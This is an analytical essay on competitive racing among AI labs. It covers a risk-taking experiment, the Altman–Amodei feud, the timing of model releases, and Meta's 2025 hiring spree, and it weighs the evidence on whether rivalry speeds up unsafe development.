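Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested risk-taking in a game about technology companies. They analysed data from 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did.

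The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they were level. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version.

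The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each expect 59 units. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize. Even in the version with a 90 per cent maximum, this would carry only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raise the player's expected payoff to about 99 units. But if both players always chose Unsafe in that version, each would expect only about 7.

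The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The findings that follow come from exploratory analysis, a search for patterns the researchers had not committed to testing, so they are more likely to be flukes.

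The most reliable pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

A player's position also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of playing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one of the two full models and not significant in the other. Being ahead did not seem to lower the odds in the same way for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

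These results suggest that the fear of losing position matters more than being level with a rival. They also fit the earlier experiments in which players who fell behind tried less hard. Cutting corners is an easier way to catch up than working harder, and in this game losers risked nothing by doing it, because only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback. A lab that falls behind might therefore spend less on research and still become more dangerous.

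The players were also strangers with no feud between them, but they still responded to one another's unsafe moves. Personal rivalry might strengthen that response, but two lab leaders who got on well could respond to each other in the same way.

### Disputes that created new labs

Competition among the leading labs has become personal. Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The two men founded OpenAI with others that December. Musk left its board in 2018 and started his own lab, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's non-profit mission, and Altman's email later became an exhibit in the lawsuit.

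Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to create Anthropic. He thought Altman was commercialising the technology too quickly, according to DT Next. Many OpenAI employees saw the departure as a rebuke to Altman, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express published in June 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began at least partly because people fell out or distrusted whoever was ahead. The small field may have contributed to these disputes, but feuds can also add competitors and increase the hostility between them.

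In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding a team and increasing enmity between teams both make disaster more likely. When teams know nothing about capabilities and cutting corners counts as much as capability, adding a third team raises the probability of disaster from zero to 33 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. If the third team formed through a split that also raised enmity to 0.7, the probability would be 52 per cent.

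Enmity of this kind can exist without personal dislike. Altman's email expressed a view about who should control AI, and Amodei left OpenAI over how carefully it was developing the technology. A leader who believes a rival is careless has a reason to hurry for the sake of safety. An apology would not remove that reason, so it may be harder to overcome than wounded pride.

Hostility can also prevent labs from merging. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, its directors spoke to Amodei about combining OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership. A former OpenAI executive confirmed in a deposition that the board had considered the idea, though only "extremely briefly". Altman returned within days. Three people told Reuters that the proposal had infuriated many employees and that their anger lasted.

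### Advertisements, a summit and a military contract

The feud became more public in 2026. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked advertising in chatbots. Altman called them "deceptive" and said they misrepresented OpenAI's plans for advertisements in ChatGPT. At an AI summit in India the same month, Prime Minister Narendra Modi encouraged the technology executives on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei, standing next to each other, only touched elbows.

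The next dispute was over how the American military could use AI. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred its technology from defence contracts. Within hours of the talks breaking down, Altman announced that OpenAI had signed a deal of its own.

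Amodei told his staff in a memo that OpenAI's messaging was "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are". OpenAI employees also questioned the timing, and at least one left for Anthropic. Altman later wrote that the company should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", although he said he had been trying to calm the dispute.

Altman's own admission is unusually good evidence of haste, but much weaker evidence that his feud with Amodei caused it. Defence contracts are valuable, and a chief executive who had never met Amodei might have moved just as quickly when a competitor lost one.

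### The race to list shares

Both companies also wanted to be the first to sell shares to the public. In May 2026, many advisers still expected OpenAI to take the first formal step. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with American regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. The Indian Express reported that executives at both companies pressed their advisers for information about the other's plans, and that some banks working for both set up internal barriers to prevent leaks.

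Three unnamed people in the same report said Altman clashed with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, over whether the company could meet its obligations on such a short timetable. They said he told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Another person said Friar had since told advisers the leadership agreed on the timing. After Anthropic's filing, Altman said on CNBC that he did not want to rush.

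If the account of the clash is right, a chief executive overrode a warning in order to keep up with a competitor. But going public first has clear financial advantages, because the first company gets early access to investors' money and can influence how they value both companies. Lyft raced Uber to the stock market in 2019 for similar reasons.

The first company to go public may also influence how investors compare revenue. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a partner such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue, including the partner's share. OpenAI counts only what remains after it has paid Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 in revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees in an April memo that the company considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic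 replied that it follows established accounting practice.

Hurrying to list its shares could lead a company to hurry its models too, because a company about to sell shares has an extra reason to avoid delaying products that investors expect. But nothing in the reporting on the clash with Friar shows that OpenAI cut safety work to meet the listing timetable.

### Would the labs have acted differently without the feuds?

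Commercial motives would explain nearly all of these actions. A company that had no quarrel with Anthropic would still want Anthropic's customers, a defence contract and the first chance to influence investors. The clearest exception is the two men's refusal to join hands in India, which brought neither of them any obvious commercial benefit. That refusal is the best evidence of personal dislike, but it had no effect on safety, and the decisions that could affect safety all have other explanations.

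Reuters calls the tension between Altman and Amodei "the driving force" in the AI revolution, but many details come from unnamed people, who may have their own reasons for blaming a colleague or a competitor. These details include the claim that a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot led Altman to hurry the launch of ChatGPT. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry. The memos, the deposition and Altman's own post are better sources, though a memo meant to encourage staff is likely to exaggerate how bad the other company is.

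Rivals can also hold back. Kilduff and colleagues note that companies that meet repeatedly in several markets sometimes compete less aggressively because each fears retaliation. The feud between Altman and Amodei also hasn't stopped them from agreeing in public about safety. For example, Altman endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace frontier development.

The psychological research makes it plausible that the feud adds to the commercial pressure. The best field evidence, from football coaches and programmers, suggests that the effect is modest. The large effects came from students who made quick decisions for little money and had no board, lawyers or safety team to restrain them. Still, a small change in a leader's willingness to take risks could matter a great deal if it affected one decision about a dangerous model.

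The football study also suggests a fairer test of the labs. To and his co-authors compared how the same teams behaved against rivals and against other opponents in similar situations. A similar test would compare OpenAI's response to a strong release from Anthropic with its response to an equally strong one from Google. If OpenAI hurried about as much in both cases, the feud would explain little of its haste.

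## How have OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reacted to each other's releases?

Two labs can launch models in the same week by coincidence, so timing alone is weak evidence that one hurried because of the other. In a few cases, a memo, an interview or an insider's account also gives a reason for the timing.

### ChatGPT and a rumour about Claude

In early 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. The company later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. OpenAI had two similar projects, a "super-assistant" and a chat interface that its co-founder John Schulman was building. According to the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, OpenAI considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

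In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November. If OpenAI had firmly planned to launch in March 2023, the rumours brought the launch forward by roughly three and a half months.

Reuters based this account on four unnamed people recalling events from more than three years earlier. The Atlantic had told much the same story in November 2023, closer to the events, although the two reports may share sources. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave a less dramatic account on the record. In OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, he recalls that weeks before the launch, executives spent a whole meeting debating whether to release the tool, and some doubted it was worth their time. Both accounts could be true, since executives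 who were unsure about a product might still have wanted to release it before a rival's.

Few people at OpenAI seem to have thought that much depended on the launch of ChatGPT. An account quoted by Willison (2023) describes it as so low-key that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise it had happened. The highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, but ChatGPT had a million within five days. OpenAI hurried even though it didn't expect anything close to a winner-take-all prize.

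OpenAI was also reacting to a product that Anthropic was deliberately holding back. Anthropic's restraint, which OpenAI may not have known about, didn't lead OpenAI to hold back too.

### Google's "code red" and Bard

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. The New York Times reported on 21 December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) attributes the code red to Pichai, but Pichai told the Times's Hard Fork podcast in March 2023 that he had not issued one himself.

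Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release.

In 2025 Pichai said, as Goldman reports, that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said the chatbot still had many problems and had not yet reached a level that people would have accepted from Google. Pichai is a good source on Google's plans, but he was speaking years later and had an interest in presenting the delay as caution. If he was right, ChatGPT may have brought Bard forward by a few months at most.

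Google merged its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released the first Gemini model that December. The Decoder's *Altman memo* traces both the merger and the Gemini models to the code red. Those changes probably mattered more to the race than Bard's launch date did.

### OpenAI's "code red"

Three years later, OpenAI was reacting to Google. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it led many benchmarks. Gemini's monthly users had already grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. On 1 December, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff.

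The Information first reported the memo's contents, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed them through its own sources. Altman postponed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a service that writes personal briefings. OpenAI moved staff and computing to ChatGPT's everyday behaviour and to image generation, where Google had also just released a strong model. OpenAI expected this arrangement to last about eight weeks. It released a new image model on 16 December, according to Fortune (2025).

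In *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman also told teams to pause work on AGI and on the video app Sora. If so, pressure from Google led OpenAI to speed up work on its main product and slow some of its more ambitious research. This was a strong reaction by the usual measures, but it may have done little to bring dangerous capabilities closer.

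People at OpenAI disagree about whether the code red also brought GPT-5.2 forward. The Verge's sources, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, said OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but moved it up to 9 December because of competitors. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that customers such as Notion and Shopify had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the memo.

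Simo spoke on the record, but she had a reason to play down any haste. The Verge's account relies on anonymous sources but is more specific. Even if it is right, the launch moved by less than three weeks, since the original date was also in December. The frontier usually advances 14 points a year on the Epoch index, which is less than one point in three weeks.

Gemini 3 also did less damage than OpenAI had feared. Altman, who had recently reorganised much of the company in response, says so in Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* and expects the code red to end in January.

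### Two launches within minutes

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex minutes later. Constellation Research called them "dueling models" in *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026). Both labs presented their models as useful for office work as well as programming (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). OpenAI had launched its Codex app on the Monday of that week (Ropek, *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*, 2026).

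The timing is certain, but the reason for it is unclear. Models take far longer than minutes to build, so if OpenAI reacted to Anthropic, it could only have changed the day or hour of its release. Labs often show new models to customers and reporters in advance, so rivals may hear of the date. This episode is therefore better evidence of competition for attention than of faster development.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told Reuters that people now bet that OpenAI will soon follow any Anthropic release, "and vice versa". Both claims can be roughly checked against the release record.

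### The main releases since August 2025

The table lists the models that each lab presented as its best, or as its best for coding, by announcement date. It leaves out cheaper ranges such as Gemini Flash, and some intermediate models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Most of the dates come from the labs' own announcements. Reports differ on when Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon. The table uses 30 September, the date of the announcement covered in 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) says Argon came two weeks before Carbon, which would be about 14 October. The later date would make Argon's gap 22 days instead of 8, but would not change the counts of close followers or the median waits below.

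| Date | Lab | Model | Days since another lab's last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | – |
| 7 August | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 2 |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 |
| 12 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 44 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 |
| 24 November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 |
| 11 December | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 17 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
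| 5 February | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 |
| 19 February | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| 5 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 14 |
| 16 April | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 7 |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 30 |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 54 |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 2 |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 |
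| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 8 |
| 28 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 36 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 |

Four of OpenAI's nine models came out within a week after a model from Anthropic or Google. If OpenAI had picked its dates at random from the working days in this period, about two would have fallen in that window on average, and four or more would have done so roughly one time in eight. The clustering is therefore suggestive but not convincing.

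The result also depends heavily on how one release is dated, so it shouldn't be treated as strong evidence. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, but at first only some cybersecurity specialists could use it. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. If Carbon is dated from its general release, GPT-6.2 Astra also falls within a week of a rival's model. Five of OpenAI's nine models then count as close followers, which would happen by chance only about one time in 40.

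Anthropic's releases show no such pattern. Two of its nine models came out within a week after one from OpenAI or Google, as many as chance would produce. One of them, Opus 4.6, actually came out minutes before OpenAI's model. The table therefore gives some evidence that OpenAI follows Anthropic, but none that Anthropic follows OpenAI.

The table also allows a small comparison of OpenAI's responses to Anthropic and to Google. The median wait for OpenAI's next model was 8 days after an Anthropic model and about 21 days after a Google model. After a random day, it would have been about 30. One would expect a shorter wait after Anthropic's models if the feud between Altman and Amodei mattered, but the table has only four Google models, and the one documented case in which OpenAI reorganised its work was a response to Google.

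### Why launches might bunch together anyway

Frequent releases make coincidences likely, especially if smaller products count. Between GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, OpenAI listed six other product releases, an average of one every 11 days. On about two-thirds of the days in that period, OpenAI's next release came within a week, whatever its rivals did. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on the same day that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and a reporter could easily present the two launches as a direct contest.

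Labs also keep similar release calendars. None of the models in the table came out at a weekend, and OpenAI launched seven of its nine on a Thursday. No lab launched a main model between 11 December and 5 February, which left fewer weeks for launches. Conferences explain little of the timing here, since Google holds its main developer conference in May and released none of its four models that month.

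New chips could lead labs to release models in the same season, because labs that rent the same generation of Nvidia chips tend to get them at around the same time and may then finish training close together. But Google trains on its own chips, and chip deliveries can't explain releases two days apart.

Investors may have influenced the timing of the latest launches. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before it began presenting its shares to investors, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week later, only days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted. OpenAI may have chosen the date to draw attention away from Anthropic, or it may simply have been ready, having had no updated Astra since it dropped the previous version in September.

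Governments have also affected the timing of launches. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 from June to 9 July at the request of the American government, which was worried about misuse, according to Reuters' *OpenAI set to launch most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after an export control order of 12 June, according to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). The 30-day gap before GPT-5.6 in the table is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would have responded to Fable 5 without government intervention.

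### An outsider's model: DeepSeek R1

A strong model from outside the leading group can also make labs hurry. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A week later, Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He was more open about hurrying because of DeepSeek than OpenAI was about GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's first model after R1 was o3-mini, released 11 days later on 31 January. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 appeared, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, so the launch was on schedule. A clearer response came on 6 February, when OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek already did with R1. On the Big Technology podcast in December 2025, Altman said that DeepSeek had also led to a code red.

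Anthropic seems to have reacted less. It released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February, 35 days after R1. But three people told Reuters that Amodei had moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. That was probably before R1 was public, so Anthropic had changed its research in response to OpenAI, and DeepSeek affected at most the launch date.

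DeepSeek, an outsider, alarmed OpenAI about as much as Google did at the end of the year. But DeepSeek was only about four months behind OpenAI on reasoning models, which is unusually close for a lab outside the top group. This one case suggests, but doesn't prove, that how far behind a lab is matters more than whether it is one of the usual three. Merging two of the leaders would therefore not necessarily remove the pressure, because a newcomer could restore it with a single release.

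### Faster launches and faster research

The documented reactions moved launches by days to a few months, which counts as racing. But in the two best-documented cases, OpenAI had already done the hard research. It had two chat projects under way before the rumours about Claude, and customers were testing GPT-5.2 before the code red.

A lab can keep launching products while its research slows. In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after safety incidents, and Bloomberg reported on 17 November that it had only recently resumed. Meanwhile, OpenAI released products including GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, so someone who looked only at launch dates might have thought it was speeding up.

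The direction of research is a little easier to trace. OpenAI's reasoning models changed what Anthropic worked on in 2024. After Anthropic's coding tool quickly became popular in late 2025, OpenAI moved more resources into its own, Codex. In both cases, a lab copied a rival's priorities, but labs can change direction without working faster. Measuring whether rivalry speeds up research would require records of when each lab started its training runs and how much computing and staff time it gave them before and after a rival's release. The labs keep most of those records private.

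## What did Meta's 2025 hiring spree do to the race?

Labs keep their training schedules private, but the news usually gets out when a leading researcher changes employer. In 2025 Meta tried to hire researchers from nearly all its main competitors at once. Its offers and the amounts competitors paid to keep their staff give some idea of how much labs will spend to move faster.

### From Llama 4 to a new laboratory

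Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025 to a poor reception. The Express Tribune's *Meta to invest $14 billion in Scale AI* describes Zuckerberg as increasingly frustrated that rivals such as OpenAI seemed ahead in models and consumer products. He began approaching researchers himself by email and WhatsApp, according to a Wall Street Journal report in To Vima.

In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which labels data for training models (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts*, 2025). It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The shares carried no votes, according to *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025). But Scale also labelled data for Google and OpenAI, which then had to decide whether to keep using a supplier that a competitor nearly half owned.

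Meta then set up a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer, as Outlook India's *Meta Escalates AGI Race With Launch Of Superintelligence Labs* reported. The early recruits included seven OpenAI researchers. According to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, four of them had worked on projects such as GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o1 and o3. The other three, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had helped set up OpenAI's Zurich office after leaving Google DeepMind.

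By late August, Meta had hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic, according to Republic World's *Why Meta Suddenly Froze AI Hiring After A Billion-Dollar Talent Hunt*. Meta then paused hiring in its AI division. Dawn's *Meta freezes AI hiring, calls it ‘basic organisational planning’* (2025) put the total at more than 50.

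### What Meta offered

The most famous figure for Meta's offers came from a competitor, Altman, who said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted (Quartz, *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses*). Ten days later, four well-known OpenAI researchers signed with Meta. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was "being dishonest" (Shibu, 2025, *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*). Beyer denied getting such a bonus, according to The Decoder.

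Bosworth acknowledged that Meta had offered some people $100 million in total compensation. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* says that WIRED, without naming a source, described this sum as the first year's pay in larger multi-year deals. Fortune (2025) reports packages of up to $300 million over four years, typically made up of salary, shares and a signing bonus. According to the reporting that ACS cites, none of the people offered the largest of these packages came from OpenAI.

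The highest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Entrepreneur magazine reported that it was worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch turned it down, but joined Meta later that year.

| Reported sum | Period | Offered to | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonus | on joining | OpenAI staff | Altman's claim, which Meta denied |
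| $100 million in total pay | reportedly the first year | some new hires | Bosworth acknowledged the sum, but not the period |
| Up to $300 million | four years | a few top researchers | unnamed sources |
| $200 million | several years | Ruoming Pang of Apple | press reports |
| Up to $1.5 billion | at least six years | Andrew Tulloch | press reports |

A package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year, and Tulloch's offer averages at most $250 million a year. Headlines that compare a one-year total with a six-year total make the differences look larger than they were.

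### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He said OpenAI was "recalibrating" pay, but he would not be unfair to others to keep people. Altman called Meta's conduct "somewhat distasteful" in a message that Gizmodo quotes.

In his memo, Chen also told staff that OpenAI had become too concerned with keeping pace with competitors' products. He called AGI the "main quest" and the skirmishes with Meta a "side quest". But that December, during the code red over Gemini, Altman reportedly ordered that ChatGPT come before AGI work.

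In August, the day before GPT-5's launch, Altman announced a special award for about a third of OpenAI's workforce, citing "movement in the market", according to *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025). About 1,000 people would get quarterly payments over two years. The Free Press Journal (2025) reports totals in the mid-single-digit millions for top researchers and hundreds of thousands for engineers.

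OpenAI also began giving new employees shares sooner. Most companies make them wait a year. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December, according to Nusca (2025) in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*. The April change came before Meta's offers, so the hiring spree can't explain both changes.

Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast in July 2025 that Anthropic would not abandon its standard pay levels to match individual offers. Rivals offered Anthropic's employees as much as $500 million that summer, and most of them declined, according to a New York Times report in The Telegraph India. Anthropic may have lost few employees for reasons beyond loyalty, since The Decoder reports that it was not a major target for Meta's recruiters.

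### Who stayed and who soon left

Losing more than 20 people to Meta hurt OpenAI less than the memo might suggest. If 1,000 people were a third of its workforce, those who left were under 1 per cent of its staff, though they included some of its best-known researchers. Chen, who had an obvious interest in playing down Meta's success, later said that it had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of those had turned it down, according to Fortune (2025).

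Some of Meta's recruits soon left. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI within a month, according to WIRED's reporting in The Decoder (2025), and Meta confirmed that Knight had left its core team after a few weeks. Many people also moved from Meta to OpenAI, as The Information's *OpenAI Readies Itself for Its Facebook Era* describes, so counting only Meta's recruits overstates its gains.

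### Why bidding for people is a form of racing

A lab that hires a competitor's researcher gains her work and deprives the competitor of it. Suppose two evenly matched labs have 50 senior researchers each, all equally good, and each lab's chance of finishing first equals its share of the 100 researchers. Finishing first is worth $10 billion more than finishing second. Each researcher's work also earns her employer $10 million, whichever lab finishes first.

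If lab A hires a newcomer from a university, it has 51 of the 101 researchers. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 50.5 per cent, which is worth about $50 million. If it hires someone from lab B instead, it has 51 of 100, and its chance rises to 51 per cent, which is worth $100 million. Half of that gain comes from weakening B. Her ordinary work is worth another $10 million, so A would pay up to $110 million for her, eleven times what she would be worth to a lab with no rival.

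B would lose the same $110 million if she left, so it would pay up to that amount to keep her. If it does, both labs still have an even chance of winning, and the bidding has mainly made the researcher much richer. If B's other 49 researchers then each want an extra $100 million too, the total comes to $5 billion, the full value of an even chance at the prize. A lab might therefore sensibly refuse to match offers, as Anthropic did, even if it loses a few people.

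The price of a researcher depends more on the shortage of candidates than on the number of labs. With 1,000 researchers instead of 100, poaching one would be worth only $10 million. If ten labs had ten researchers each, poaching one would still raise a lab's chance by one percentage point, so she would be worth as much as she is with two labs. But an equally good newcomer would be worth $89 million to one of the ten labs, compared with $50 million to one of the two. Having few labs therefore makes poaching more attractive relative to training new people.

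High pay does not prove that labs are racing, though. Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, so a researcher who made that spending 0.1 per cent more useful would be worth up to $145 million even if Meta had no rivals.

### Did Meta catch up?

Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, ten months after it hired Wang. In September, Meta was still about six months behind the leader on the Epoch index, but in November Arena's voters ranked its Muse Wonder near the top. Meta had become one of the eight labs that a loose count treats as contenders, but it had not caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

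Meta was also spending far more on chips and data centres, so it is unclear how much the recruits contributed. Tulloch stayed for less than a year. He delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant in September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

The labs that lost people did not obviously fall behind. OpenAI, which lost the most to Meta, was narrowly ahead on the Epoch index when it released GPT-6 Astra more than a year later. Google also lost senior researchers in June 2026, when Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, left for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, reported doubts about whether the lab could stay at the forefront. Within five months, Google briefly had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. Shazeer and Jumper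 may have done much of the groundwork before they left, but Google's recovery suggests that large labs can absorb such losses better than the bids for their staff imply.

### Higher pay, but faster research?

Pay for the most sought-after people clearly rose. Axios judged in *Zuck's AI moonshot* (2025) that Zuckerberg had "dramatically reset the market". Walker found in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers at start-ups had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year, while the average package for new start-up employees was half its 2022 size. By January 2026 the bidding had spread to companies that build products on the labs' models. Renbarger and Weber heard that the coding company Cursor had offered an intern $20 million, as they reported in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* (2026).

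At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 and came to about 46 per cent of revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Meta's offers explain only part of this, because OpenAI's valuation was also rising fast, which made the same number of shares worth more.

There is much less evidence that research sped up. Between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score on the Epoch index rose by about 15 points a year, close to its usual pace. METR found faster progress in Anthropic's internal data from October 2025, but the spree is unlikely to have caused it. Anthropic lost only two people to Meta and is not known to have hired anyone at the level of pay Meta offered.

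Many of the moves only shifted researchers from one lab to another. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai worked for DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta within about a year. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned in early 2026 and joined Meta that August. Such moves can still speed up research if people bring ideas with them or get more computing power, but they can also slow it down, since each one interrupts a project. On this evidence, the spree increased researchers' pay much more than it sped up research.

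### What happened to safety staff

The best-known recruits of 2025 built models, and the reporting names hardly any safety researchers among them. But OpenAI included its safety teams in the August award, perhaps because it feared losing them too. Higher pay at the labs may also affect outside oversight, because governments compete for some of the same people and cannot pay nearly as much. Axios noted that the spree had made it harder for the US government to recruit technologists.

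In June 2026, a year after the hiring spree, Meta recruited a safety team by hiring the founders and staff of Virtue AI, a security start-up that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the American standards institute NIST. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* lists automated searches for weaknesses in AI systems among the start-up's products. Meta let the team go after four months. In *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, Gold (2026) reports that a spokesman blamed clashing work styles and said the division remained focused on safety. One failed hire is weak evidence about a company's priorities, but Meta did lose a safety team it had recently chosen to recruit.

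### Was this the effect of a newcomer?

People who think that more labs mean more racing can cite Meta's hiring spree as evidence. Meta had fallen behind and tried to catch up by spending on new hires, and pay jumped. Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* says Meta "fired the starting pistol". If so, an extra bidder was the cause, and the race would have been calmer with only the three leaders.

That is a fair reading of the jump in pay, but the leading labs were already hiring from one another. OpenAI hired Beyer and his two colleagues from DeepMind in late 2024. The same year, Google paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought Shazeer back from his start-up, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies*. His move to OpenAI in 2026, and Jumper's to Anthropic, did not involve Meta. Meta may have been more willing to start a bidding war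 because it had fewer leading researchers to lose if others retaliated.

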